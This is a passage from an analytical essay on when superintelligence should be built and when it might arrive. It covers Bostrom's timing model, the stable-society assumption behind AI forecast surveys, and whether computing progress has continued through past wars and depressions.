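Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed recent case that delaying AI does harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If superintelligence ended all deaths at once, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths, though that is an extreme upper limit.

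In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The 1,400 figure assumes that a person keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, launching still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

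Waiting can make sense if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* the rate at which research shrinks the risk. From Bostrom's equations, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*).

Putting in different speeds of safety research gives these results:

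| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

When safety research is slow, people gain little safety by waiting and keep dying of other causes, so the formula favors an early launch even at a very high risk. Bostrom's later versions are more cautious. They include people's reluctance to gamble with their lives and allow safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. He favors fast progress toward AGI followed by a short pause before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If tests could reveal how dangerous the system was, developers should use the results to decide when to deploy it, rather than fix a date in advance.

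These results count only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and counting them makes the tolerable risk much smaller. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that someone who wants to maximize total well-being should care about safety far more than speed. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish decision makers would accept a higher one.

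In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that finding the best timeline would require considering other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reaction seems fair to the 69 percent in the table, but less fair to Bostrom's recommendation to pause just before deployment, when Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good.

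The argument shows that caution about AI can lead to deaths, which critics leave out when they count only the dangers of AI. But it gives no reason to postpone mitigation, since closing a coal plant doesn't delay a cure for cancer. Limiting electricity for data centers might delay one, so governments should consider that risk before imposing a limit.

### Changing priorities without abandoning mitigation

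In the model of Ye and colleagues, a planner who expects more from AI invests more in it relative to cutting emissions. In 2025 the planner spends about 1 cent on cutting emissions for every dollar of AI investment if AI resembles earlier information technology, but only 0.2 cents if it starts a new industrial revolution. By 2050 the amounts are 16 and 3 cents. Total spending on cutting emissions is still higher in the industrial-revolution case, because a richer economy has more emissions to cut.

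Whether it is reasonable to wait also depends on the measure. A government could reasonably postpone a very expensive plant for removing carbon dioxide if researchers expected AI to find a better material within two years. But a government that approves a coal plant, hoping AI will clean up the pollution later, commits the country to decades of emissions. And a health ministry that buys no masks because AI may soon design a universal vaccine is betting that no pandemic will start before then.

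## Where do singularity forecasts assume a stable society, and why?

Anyone waiting for AI to solve a crisis needs to know when it will arrive, but many published dates are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an event only if something else holds. The usual condition is the stability assumption, that no war, collapse, catastrophe or deliberate halt interrupts technical progress. Some forecasters write it into their question, and others leave it unstated. Journalists and even researchers often omit it when they quote the result.

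### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

The clearest statement of the condition comes from philosophy. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument runs:

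1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that, on the same condition.
4. So, absent defeaters, superintelligence will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers names three kinds. The first is disaster, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. The second is disinclination, when people or their AI systems do not want to build anything more intelligent. The third is active prevention, when someone blocks the research, perhaps because they think a singularity would be bad.

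Chalmers needs the phrase because he argues from what people will be able to do to what will exist. He supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it on a computer, and that the emulation would be AI. This shows only that people could make AI. To conclude that they will, he relies on the principle that someone who can do a thing, wants to do it enough and finds circumstances reasonably favorable will do it. A defeater removes either the motive or the favorable circumstances.

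But the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain already assumes a long period of research. In a later reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers allowed roughly a century for simulating single cells and their connections, another for the rest of the brain's structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. A war during the second of these centuries could keep people from ever gaining the ability, yet this step in the argument omits the words "absent defeaters."

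The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was unimpressed when he heard Chalmers present the argument. Writing for IEET, a technology think tank, he paraphrased "absent defeaters" as "absent anything that may get in the way." On that reading nothing could refute the argument, because any failure to reach superintelligence would mean that something got in the way. Chalmers explicitly rules this reading out in his paper. If nobody ever finds the right algorithms, or if each gain in intelligence is so much harder than the last that progress fades away, that does not count as a defeater, and the argument is wrong. The argument therefore makes a substantial claim about a world that wants superintelligence and stays peaceful enough to pursue it.

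Chalmers admits that the boundary between a defeater and a lack of capacity is a little blurry. In 2010 he wrote that a resource shortage might count as either, and that it made little difference to his purposes. In his reply he listed resource limitations among the defeaters. Classifying them this way makes the argument harder to refute, because a skeptic who expects chips or electricity to run out no longer contradicts it.

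### Prinz's reply

Another philosopher, Jesse Prinz (2013), accepted that the claim has content and wrote that the qualification makes the likelihood of AI++ depend on the likelihood of defeaters. Someone could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still think superintelligence improbable because they think a catastrophe is probable.

Prinz gave two reasons to expect humanity to be destroyed before a singularity. The first is that superintelligent beings would run many simulated worlds, so we probably live in one, and our creators would be likely to destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that such beings would probably leave most of their simulations unobserved and would have little to fear from them. Prinz's second reason is that people may destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers replied "perhaps so, perhaps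 not" and said he was content with the limited conclusion.

That is a reasonable position for a philosopher examining where an argument leads, but it is little help in predicting what will happen. Chalmers did put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He attached no condition to either statement, so presumably they allow for defeaters, but he didn't say how much.

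The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought people shouldn't spend much time on the singularity because environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important subject. Chalmers rightly objected that one subject's importance doesn't make another unimportant, and that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think about it. But McDermott's two catastrophes are also defeaters, meaning they could prevent a singularity, so those hundred people would have to study them anyway to estimate its unconditional probability.

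### What Vinge and Bostrom say about the condition

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He dismissed the possibility of a deliberate halt, arguing that competition would keep the research going even if every government feared the technology. He said less about disasters. In a 2007 talk on what might happen if no singularity came, he still called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome for the near future. Only that adjective shows that his forecast assumes a stable society.

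Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) states the condition more formally in its "technological completion conjecture". If scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, the conjecture holds, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Society could easily meet this condition. Even a war that closed every laboratory for twenty years would not violate it, because efforts would resume afterward.

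Bostrom can set such a weak condition because the conjecture has no date. When he helped survey experts about dates, the surveys used stricter conditions. In a 2011 questionnaire, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress." Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and asked them to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption.

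In general, the nearer and more exact a forecast's date is, the more the forecast depends on a stable society. A ten-year interruption would hardly affect Chalmers's forecast of "within centuries," but it would make a forecast for 2030 wrong.

### The wording of the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey reached 2,778 of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the peer-reviewed results. Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," and they gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent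 chance by 2047.

The instruction is narrower than assuming that society as a whole stays stable, since a recession or a coup that left laboratories running would not violate it. It is also vague about deliberate halts. If a treaty stopped AI research while chemists and biologists carried on, one respondent might call that a major disruption and another might not, so respondents may have been picturing different futures when they answered.

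The calculation behind the 2047 date also assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance within five years, 50 percent within twenty and 90 percent within fifty. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the resulting curves. These curves always climb toward 100 percent, so a respondent who thought there was a one in five chance that HLMI would never arrive could influence the result only by giving very late dates.

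HLMI would also not be a singularity by itself. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that HLMI had arrived. One question described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technical progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate for a dramatic acceleration of technical progress was 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty. Anyone who uses these answers to date the singularity is therefore assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science before HLMI and that HLMI has arrived.

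The fourth survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. It moved the 50 percent date for HLMI to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10 percent of those invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those who replied. Portfolio defines HLMI but gives no stability condition. The condition probably still applies, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the group has reason to keep its surveys comparable.

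### Why are the two automation dates 69 years apart?

Some respondents in 2023 instead estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, giving a 50 percent chance by 2116. This result is odd because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Their question did not include the assumption that science would continue undisturbed.

It is tempting to conclude that the 69 years measure how much disruption AI researchers expect, but the evidence does not support this. Grace and colleagues say plainly that they don't know what causes the gap. In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) name expected disruption as one conceivable cause among several:

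- Only the question about HLMI came with the instruction about disruption.
- Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking through real jobs may have made them more cautious.
- Respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task.
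- They may have given dates for when employers would actually adopt the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility.

These other causes are worth taking seriously because much smaller changes in wording moved the answers a long way. Half of the respondents gave the year in which HLMI would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave its probability by a stated year. Both groups were asked to assume that science continued undisrupted. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. If reversing the question can double the forecast wait, a different definition and a list of jobs might add decades even if no respondent had considered war.

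The gap has also changed over time, from 75 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the fourth survey. We can't tell from the surveys whether expectations of disruption rose and fell in the same pattern.

A similar puzzle arose after a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organizers borrowed a question from the 2023 survey about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, and added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers. The added wording may have contributed to the gap, as may the more than two years between the surveys. The biggest factor may be that people worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

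AI Impacts could easily run an experiment to separate these effects, since it already gives random groups different versions of its questions. It could ask everyone about HLMI in the same words but include the instruction about disruption for only half of them. The difference between the two groups' dates would show how much the condition matters to the respondents.

### What current forecasts take for granted

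Recent forecasts differ in their assumptions as well as their dates. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, makes the strongest assumption. All its forecasts are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. These include the forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for the arrival of an "Automated Coder," an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

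This excludes more than the AI Impacts instruction does. It sets aside all three kinds of defeater: disasters, governments that slow AI down, and companies that choose to wait. If the group's technical judgment is right, its dates are close to the earliest one should expect. Any real delay, including the kind of slowdown Amodei has called for, would push arrival later.

The group acknowledged that its earlier forecasts had not made clear whether their dates allowed for slowdowns. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite. Readers who compared these forecasters' past dates may therefore have been comparing forecasts based on different assumptions.

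The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, uses a different type of condition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, it reported a median chance of 80 percent that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050. This condition excludes futures in which a catastrophe prevents AGI for the rest of the century, but panelists could still allow for delays, such as a war that pushes AGI back from 2040 to 2070. Reporting the 80 percent separately is useful because it gives readers an idea of how much the condition leaves out.

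The institute's forecast is also about what panelists will say. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, states in its summary that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the panel had instead estimated what share of panelists would choose each description of progress when the time came. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, would have given the same figure.

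On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and earn points for accuracy, the question about the first general AI system does not tell forecasters to assume a stable society. To resolve the question, a single system must meet several requirements, including passing a long adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car, and someone must publicly announce it. In late July 2026, the community's forecast was October 2032. Forecasters have a reason to allow for a ban or a chip shortage, because either would make an early date wrong and lose them points, but no such reason to allow for a catastrophe that ended Metaculus, because then nobody would award points.

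| Forecast | What it dates | Result | What it supposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | HLMI | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major negative disruption |
| The same survey | Full automation of labor | 50% by 2116 | No instruction about disruption |
| Fourth AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | Probably the same as for HLMI in 2023 |
| AI Futures Project, one forecaster's estimate | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | Progress is as fast as technically feasible |
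| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | Median of 2050 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Nothing stated |

The Metaculus forecast doesn't assume stability, yet its date is fifteen years earlier than the 2047 date, which does. Assuming stability should normally make a date earlier, but other differences between the forecasts evidently outweigh that effect. They were made at different times by different people, and a system could satisfy Metaculus's rules long before machines could do every task more cheaply than people. Subtracting one date in the table from another therefore doesn't give the size of the effect of assuming stability.

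### Silent assumptions in trend lines

Forecasters who extend a trend often assume a stable society without saying so. They can continue a line on a chart at the same slope without considering whether a war might change it. Kurzweil's growth curves are the best-known example.

The argument for a "speed explosion," which Chalmers traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and to Yudkowsky, shows how extrapolating a trend can hide the conditions it depends on. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems now do that work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, speed would become infinite within four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this process at some point. But long before then, each doubling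 would require somebody to manufacture the new processors, and the calculation leaves out the factory and the power supply that keeps it running.

The AI Futures Project's simplest model is a more careful example. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts it at 2 today. He expects the amount above 1 to double every five months and thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in roughly May 2028.

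The forecast states its assumption about technically feasible speed, but the trend it uses includes other assumptions. The five-month doubling time comes from years in which investors paid for ever more computing power. Another of the group's methods extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which its median estimate says is now growing five- to sevenfold a year. Both methods would give wrong predictions if customers or investors lost interest. It isn't clear whether a chip shortage after a financial crash would count as a technical limit or as one of the slowdowns the forecast excludes.

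The forecasters adjust for what their model might miss. Brendan Halstead, for instance, lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. But the specific problems they discuss are technical, such as a shortage of training data or AI systems that their makers can't trust. This is consistent with the condition they set on their forecasts, so the adjustment should not be read as an allowance for political or economic trouble.

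### Why forecasters add the condition

Surveys ask respondents to assume a stable society mainly to isolate the technical question. Without that assumption, a respondent who answers 2080 might think AI is very hard to build, or might think it is easy but expect a war, and nobody could tell which. The assumption also makes surveys easier to compare over time. When the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, the assumption made it more likely that researchers had changed their minds about AI rather than geopolitics.

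Assuming a stable society also suits what the respondents know. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill and expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. An expert on training neural networks has no special insight into whether two nuclear powers will go to war. Combining a good estimate with a poor one can produce a result that is worse than the good estimate alone, and nobody can judge its quality.

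Disruptions are hard to estimate, even for specialists, because the worst ones are rare and vary widely in length and severity. The AI Futures Project considered accounting for various levels of slowdown but decided that a conditional forecast would be more informative. That seems right for its purposes if readers can find an estimate of the slowdowns elsewhere.

Policy makers have a further reason to want a conditional forecast. A government might ask when dangerous AI will arrive so that it can decide whether to slow development. If the forecasters assume the government will slow development, they may give a distant date. The government may then conclude that it need not act, which would make the forecasters' assumption false. A forecast that assumes no intervention avoids this problem and lets the government compare outcomes with and without a new law.

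The condition is less suitable for someone who hopes that AI will rescue society from a crisis, because that person needs to know whether AI will arrive during the crisis. A severe enough pandemic or financial collapse is the sort of disruption that respondents had to ignore. AI itself might also cause such a disruption before HLMI arrives. In the fourth survey, according to Portfolio, around 70 percent of respondents thought that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about dangerous groups using AI to obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses. These answers measure concern rather than probability, and the question covered the next thirty years. Still, many of the researchers who assumed no major disruption when forecasting HLMI evidently think that AI could cause one.

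### How the condition disappears when people quote the date

Grace and colleagues kept the condition in their abstract, where the sentence with the 2047 date begins "If science continues undisrupted." This wording is a little looser than the instruction, which ruled out only major negative disruption. Journalists then loosened it further. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* includes the phrase in the article but not in the headline. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports a 50 percent probability by 2047 without the condition.

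Specialists also leave out the stability assumption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the 2047 date as a plain median estimate. The same passage warns that expert surveys have well-documented biases and that different wording can produce substantially different results, but it does not give the wording of this question.

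The date for full automation also tends to get less attention. In *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), AI Impacts admitted that its headline figure of 37 years to HLMI was "biasedly" leaving out answers to the similar question about automating all labor, which had produced strikingly later dates in 2016. A reader who sees only "50 percent by 2047" misses both the condition and a second answer from the same survey that is 69 years later. The omitted condition matters more to a government deciding whether to build sea walls or stockpile vaccines than to a software company, because the government is planning for the disruptions that respondents had to assume would not happen.

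## Has technical progress continued through past crises?

Assuming a stable society would do little harm to a forecast if technology kept improving through wars and depressions. Ray Kurzweil argues that computing has done so for more than a century, and his argument is the best-known reason for leaving crises out of a forecast. His evidence is weaker than it looks, because rapid progress in computing probably began only in the 1940s, much of it took place in a country that the world wars left intact, and no crisis since then has stopped research everywhere at once.

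### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) compared technology to biological evolution. Each generation of tools helps people build the next, so progress speeds up. Better technology also attracts more money, so the rate of growth increases too. Any single method eventually reaches a limit, as shrinking transistors must when they are a few atoms wide, but Kurzweil expects a new method to replace each one. By his count, integrated circuits were already the fifth method, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

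He supported this with a chart of 49 calculators and computers, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

In a clip promoting *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil, the speaker says this curve went "through thick and thin, through war and peace," and lists both world wars and the Great Depression. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the Depression a "fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential growth and said the economy then returned to where it would have been anyway. The investor Steve Jurvetson wrote in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that the pace of innovation is "exogenous to the economy," meaning that economic conditions don't affect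 it. In *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), he also credited Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, with causing economic growth.

### When did fast progress begin?

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers much the same history using data on 253 devices. Nordhaus found that computing improved by only about 3 percent a year before the 1940s, roughly as fast as the rest of the economy. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, though neighboring years fit the data about as well. After 1945, computing improved by an average of 45 percent a year on a logarithmic measure, or about 57 percent in ordinary terms.

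Between 1910 and 1940, doubling every three years would have made computing about 1,000 times better, whereas growth of 3 percent a year would have made it about 2.5 times better. Kurzweil's first period runs to 1950 and so includes the first electronic computers, which may explain some of the gap. The early data are also poor. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940. The roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated in *Figure from ROBOT* that calculators became a thousand times faster than manual methods between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus put their advantage over a skilled clerk at perhaps tenfold.

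If Nordhaus is right, the Depression could not interrupt a fast trend, because there wasn't one yet. The Second World War sped up the trend, as governments paid for machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. The war is therefore evidence that conflict can help a technology that armies want, not that technology progresses at the same rate regardless of conflict.

Evidence from outside computing better supports Kurzweil's view of the Depression. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2003 that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the United States, even though millions were unemployed.

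### How a chart can hide a lost decade

Kurzweil's charts use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies computing power by the same factor. If computing power doubled every two years and a war stopped all research for five, computers would end up nearly six times less powerful than they would otherwise have been. But on a chart tall enough to show a trillionfold increase, the curve would fall below its old path by only about a sixteenth of the chart's height. The delay would look small on the chart but matter much more to someone who needed AI during those five years.

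Technical progress has been uneven. An earlier paper by Nordhaus, summarized in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, found growth of around 80 percent a year after 1980 but less than 30 percent in the 1960s and 1970s. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticized claims of exponential trends in computing, Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had denied that there was any progress. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the AI safety research group MIRI, suggests that Kurzweil's loose use of "exponential" contributes to such confusion.

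The charts also show only the best machine of the day, wherever it was, so a crisis appears in them only if it hits every leading laboratory. In 1943 bombs destroyed the Z3, one of the first programmable computers, which Konrad Zuse had built in Berlin. This set back his work, but other people were building faster machines in Britain and the United States, so the loss did not affect the curve.

Kurzweil also chose an unusually successful technology. Nordhaus calculates that the price of electricity relative to wages fell by 6 percent a year in the half-century after its introduction, compared with 47 percent a year for computing power after the Second World War. Drug research became less productive. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, according to figures the philosopher David Thorstad (2024)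 cites in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The drug figures are at least as relevant as the computing ones to whether AI will cure diseases.

Kurzweil's second kind of chart shows major inventions arriving faster and faster throughout history. The science writer Adam Becker (2025), in a book chapter with the same title as Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that this pattern appears mostly because people remember recent events in more detail, which crowds any list of milestones toward the present. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics and the germ theory of disease, none of which fits the curve.

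### Has the curve kept its promise since 2005?

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. This gain is huge, but far smaller than the roughly 220,000-fold gain by 2023 implied by the formula in his 2005 appendix. He now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, although his theory of ever faster growth required it to fall below a year. His new chart starts in 1939, so it omits the First World War and nearly all of the Depression, though he adds in a note that rougher data extend the trend back to the 1880s.

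Other writers disagree about whether the trend held. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that it did, citing a $270 graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion operations per second. That is about 79 trillion per $1,000, less than a hundredth of the 10,000 trillion Kurzweil had forecast by around 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical essay, reaches a similar conclusion about the shortfall. Part of the gap may depend on what counts as a calculation, since in 2001 Kurzweil expected computers to switch to a simpler kind of arithmetic that would be at least a hundred times cheaper.

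### What the trend needed from society

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the semiconductor industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That is an increase of about 7 percent a year. Only a growing economy could pay for it, so Jurvetson's claim that economic conditions don't matter can't be right for this period.

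Nordhaus writes that the great gains of recent decades took place "in the world's most stable country." The wars that devastated Europe and Asia did not destroy American laboratories, where many scientists who fled Hitler continued their work. Research can move to another country after a regional disaster, but after a global one there may be no country where it can continue.

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent evidence that AI research can survive a global shock. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, yet DeepMind made its breakthrough in predicting protein structure that same year. But programmers could work from home, and the power stations and most chip factories kept running. Those conditions would not hold in a nuclear war or a long breakdown in trade.

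### Curves that reach infinity on a particular date

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because each doubling takes the same time. Some forecasts use a faster curve, in which growth is proportional to the square of size:

d*N*/d*t* = *k* × *N*²,

where *N* is the size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *N*² and adding up the changes over time gives

*N* = 1/(*k* × (*T* − *t*)),

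where the starting size fixes the date *T*. As *t* approaches *T*, the bottom of the fraction shrinks toward zero and *N* grows without limit. At *T* the formula has no value, which is what mathematicians mean by a singularity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion described earlier.

A disaster delays this kind of growth but doesn't necessarily prevent it. The time left before the curve reaches infinity is always 1/(*k* × *N*). With 20 years to go, a disaster that halved *N* would leave 40 years, and one that destroyed nine-tenths of it would leave 200. If *k* stayed the same and anything survived, the curve would still get there eventually. So a forecaster who trusts such a curve assumes that disasters leave the underlying process intact.

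Thorstad describes a model by Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18. Luis Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues applied similar mathematics to cities, where economic output rises faster than population. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Save 2050* that a major innovation can postpone the singularity in that theory, but growth then speeds up again and the next innovation has to come sooner.

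Kurzweil considered equations like this and rejected them because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge. In his own formula, growth keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date, so his date of 2045 is a judgment about when machine intelligence will have transformed life.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the most famous curve of this type in the journal *Science*. They fitted a formula to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

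*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" projects that the human population will reach infinity on that date if it keeps growing as it had in the past. The paper's explanation is that people cooperate, so a larger population gets better at overcoming whatever limits its growth.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Approximate actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
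| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The formula predicted population well for thirty years after its publication, and its estimate for 1990 was still slightly too low. But by then, population growth had already slowed. The formula requires annual growth of 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.7 percent in 1990 and 14 percent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date arrived.

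The population growth trend ended without a collapse. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have fewer than half as many now, as more children survive, more girls go to school and more couples use contraception. Greater wealth and knowledge had once supported larger populations, but people began to use them to have smaller families. A growth curve can therefore stop fitting the data even in a stable society, and it can also keep fitting for decades after the process behind it has changed.

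### Roodman's model of the world economy

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied a similar curve to the economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of world economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could explode or collapse, though he didn't believe that output would become infinite.

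Unlike Kurzweil, he included shocks in his equation. A random term pushes output up or down at every moment, and its size is based on how far output strayed from a smooth path in the past, so the model treats plagues and wars as part of ordinary history. This improves on a bare trend line, but the random term acts through many small changes, so a sudden loss of half the world's output hardly ever happens in the model. The data also include no nuclear war, and the figures for early centuries are largely guesswork.

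The world economy has grown more slowly since about 1970 than Roodman's model predicts. Population probably explains much of the gap. For most of history, higher output fed more people, whose ideas raised output further, but falling birth rates weakened that loop. AI could restore it if companies could turn output directly into more artificial researchers. Roodman's data can't show whether they will, because no such researchers existed in the period he studied.

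### Thorstad's objections to explosive growth

Thorstad's five objections concern the growth an intelligence explosion would need. The first is that growth that stays explosive all the way to superintelligence would be extraordinary, so anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence.

He then argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first, just as people fishing in a pond catch the easy fish first. Rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, for example, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Self-improving AI would also face physical limits and the bottlenecks described earlier. Transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

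His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Researchers found that in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

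This evidence depends on the scale used to measure progress. In chess, every 400 Elo rating points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so the comparison doesn't show that progress in intelligence is slow.

The objection about ideas is stronger, but developers might overcome it for a time by running more copies of an AI researcher. The chip industry coped with an 18-fold rise in difficulty by hiring more people, and copying software is easier than training engineers. Amodei's report of faster progress in 2026 is consistent with this possibility but doesn't refute Thorstad, who accepts that growth can be rapid for a while but doubts that it will last.

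Chalmers assumed that each increase in intelligence would bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than an average person and produced the computer, while an average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available.

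None of the five objections involves a war or a collapse. But if each advance requires more money, factories and electricity than the last, society has to keep increasing the supply, which makes progress easier to interrupt.

### Tainter and the collapse of complex societies

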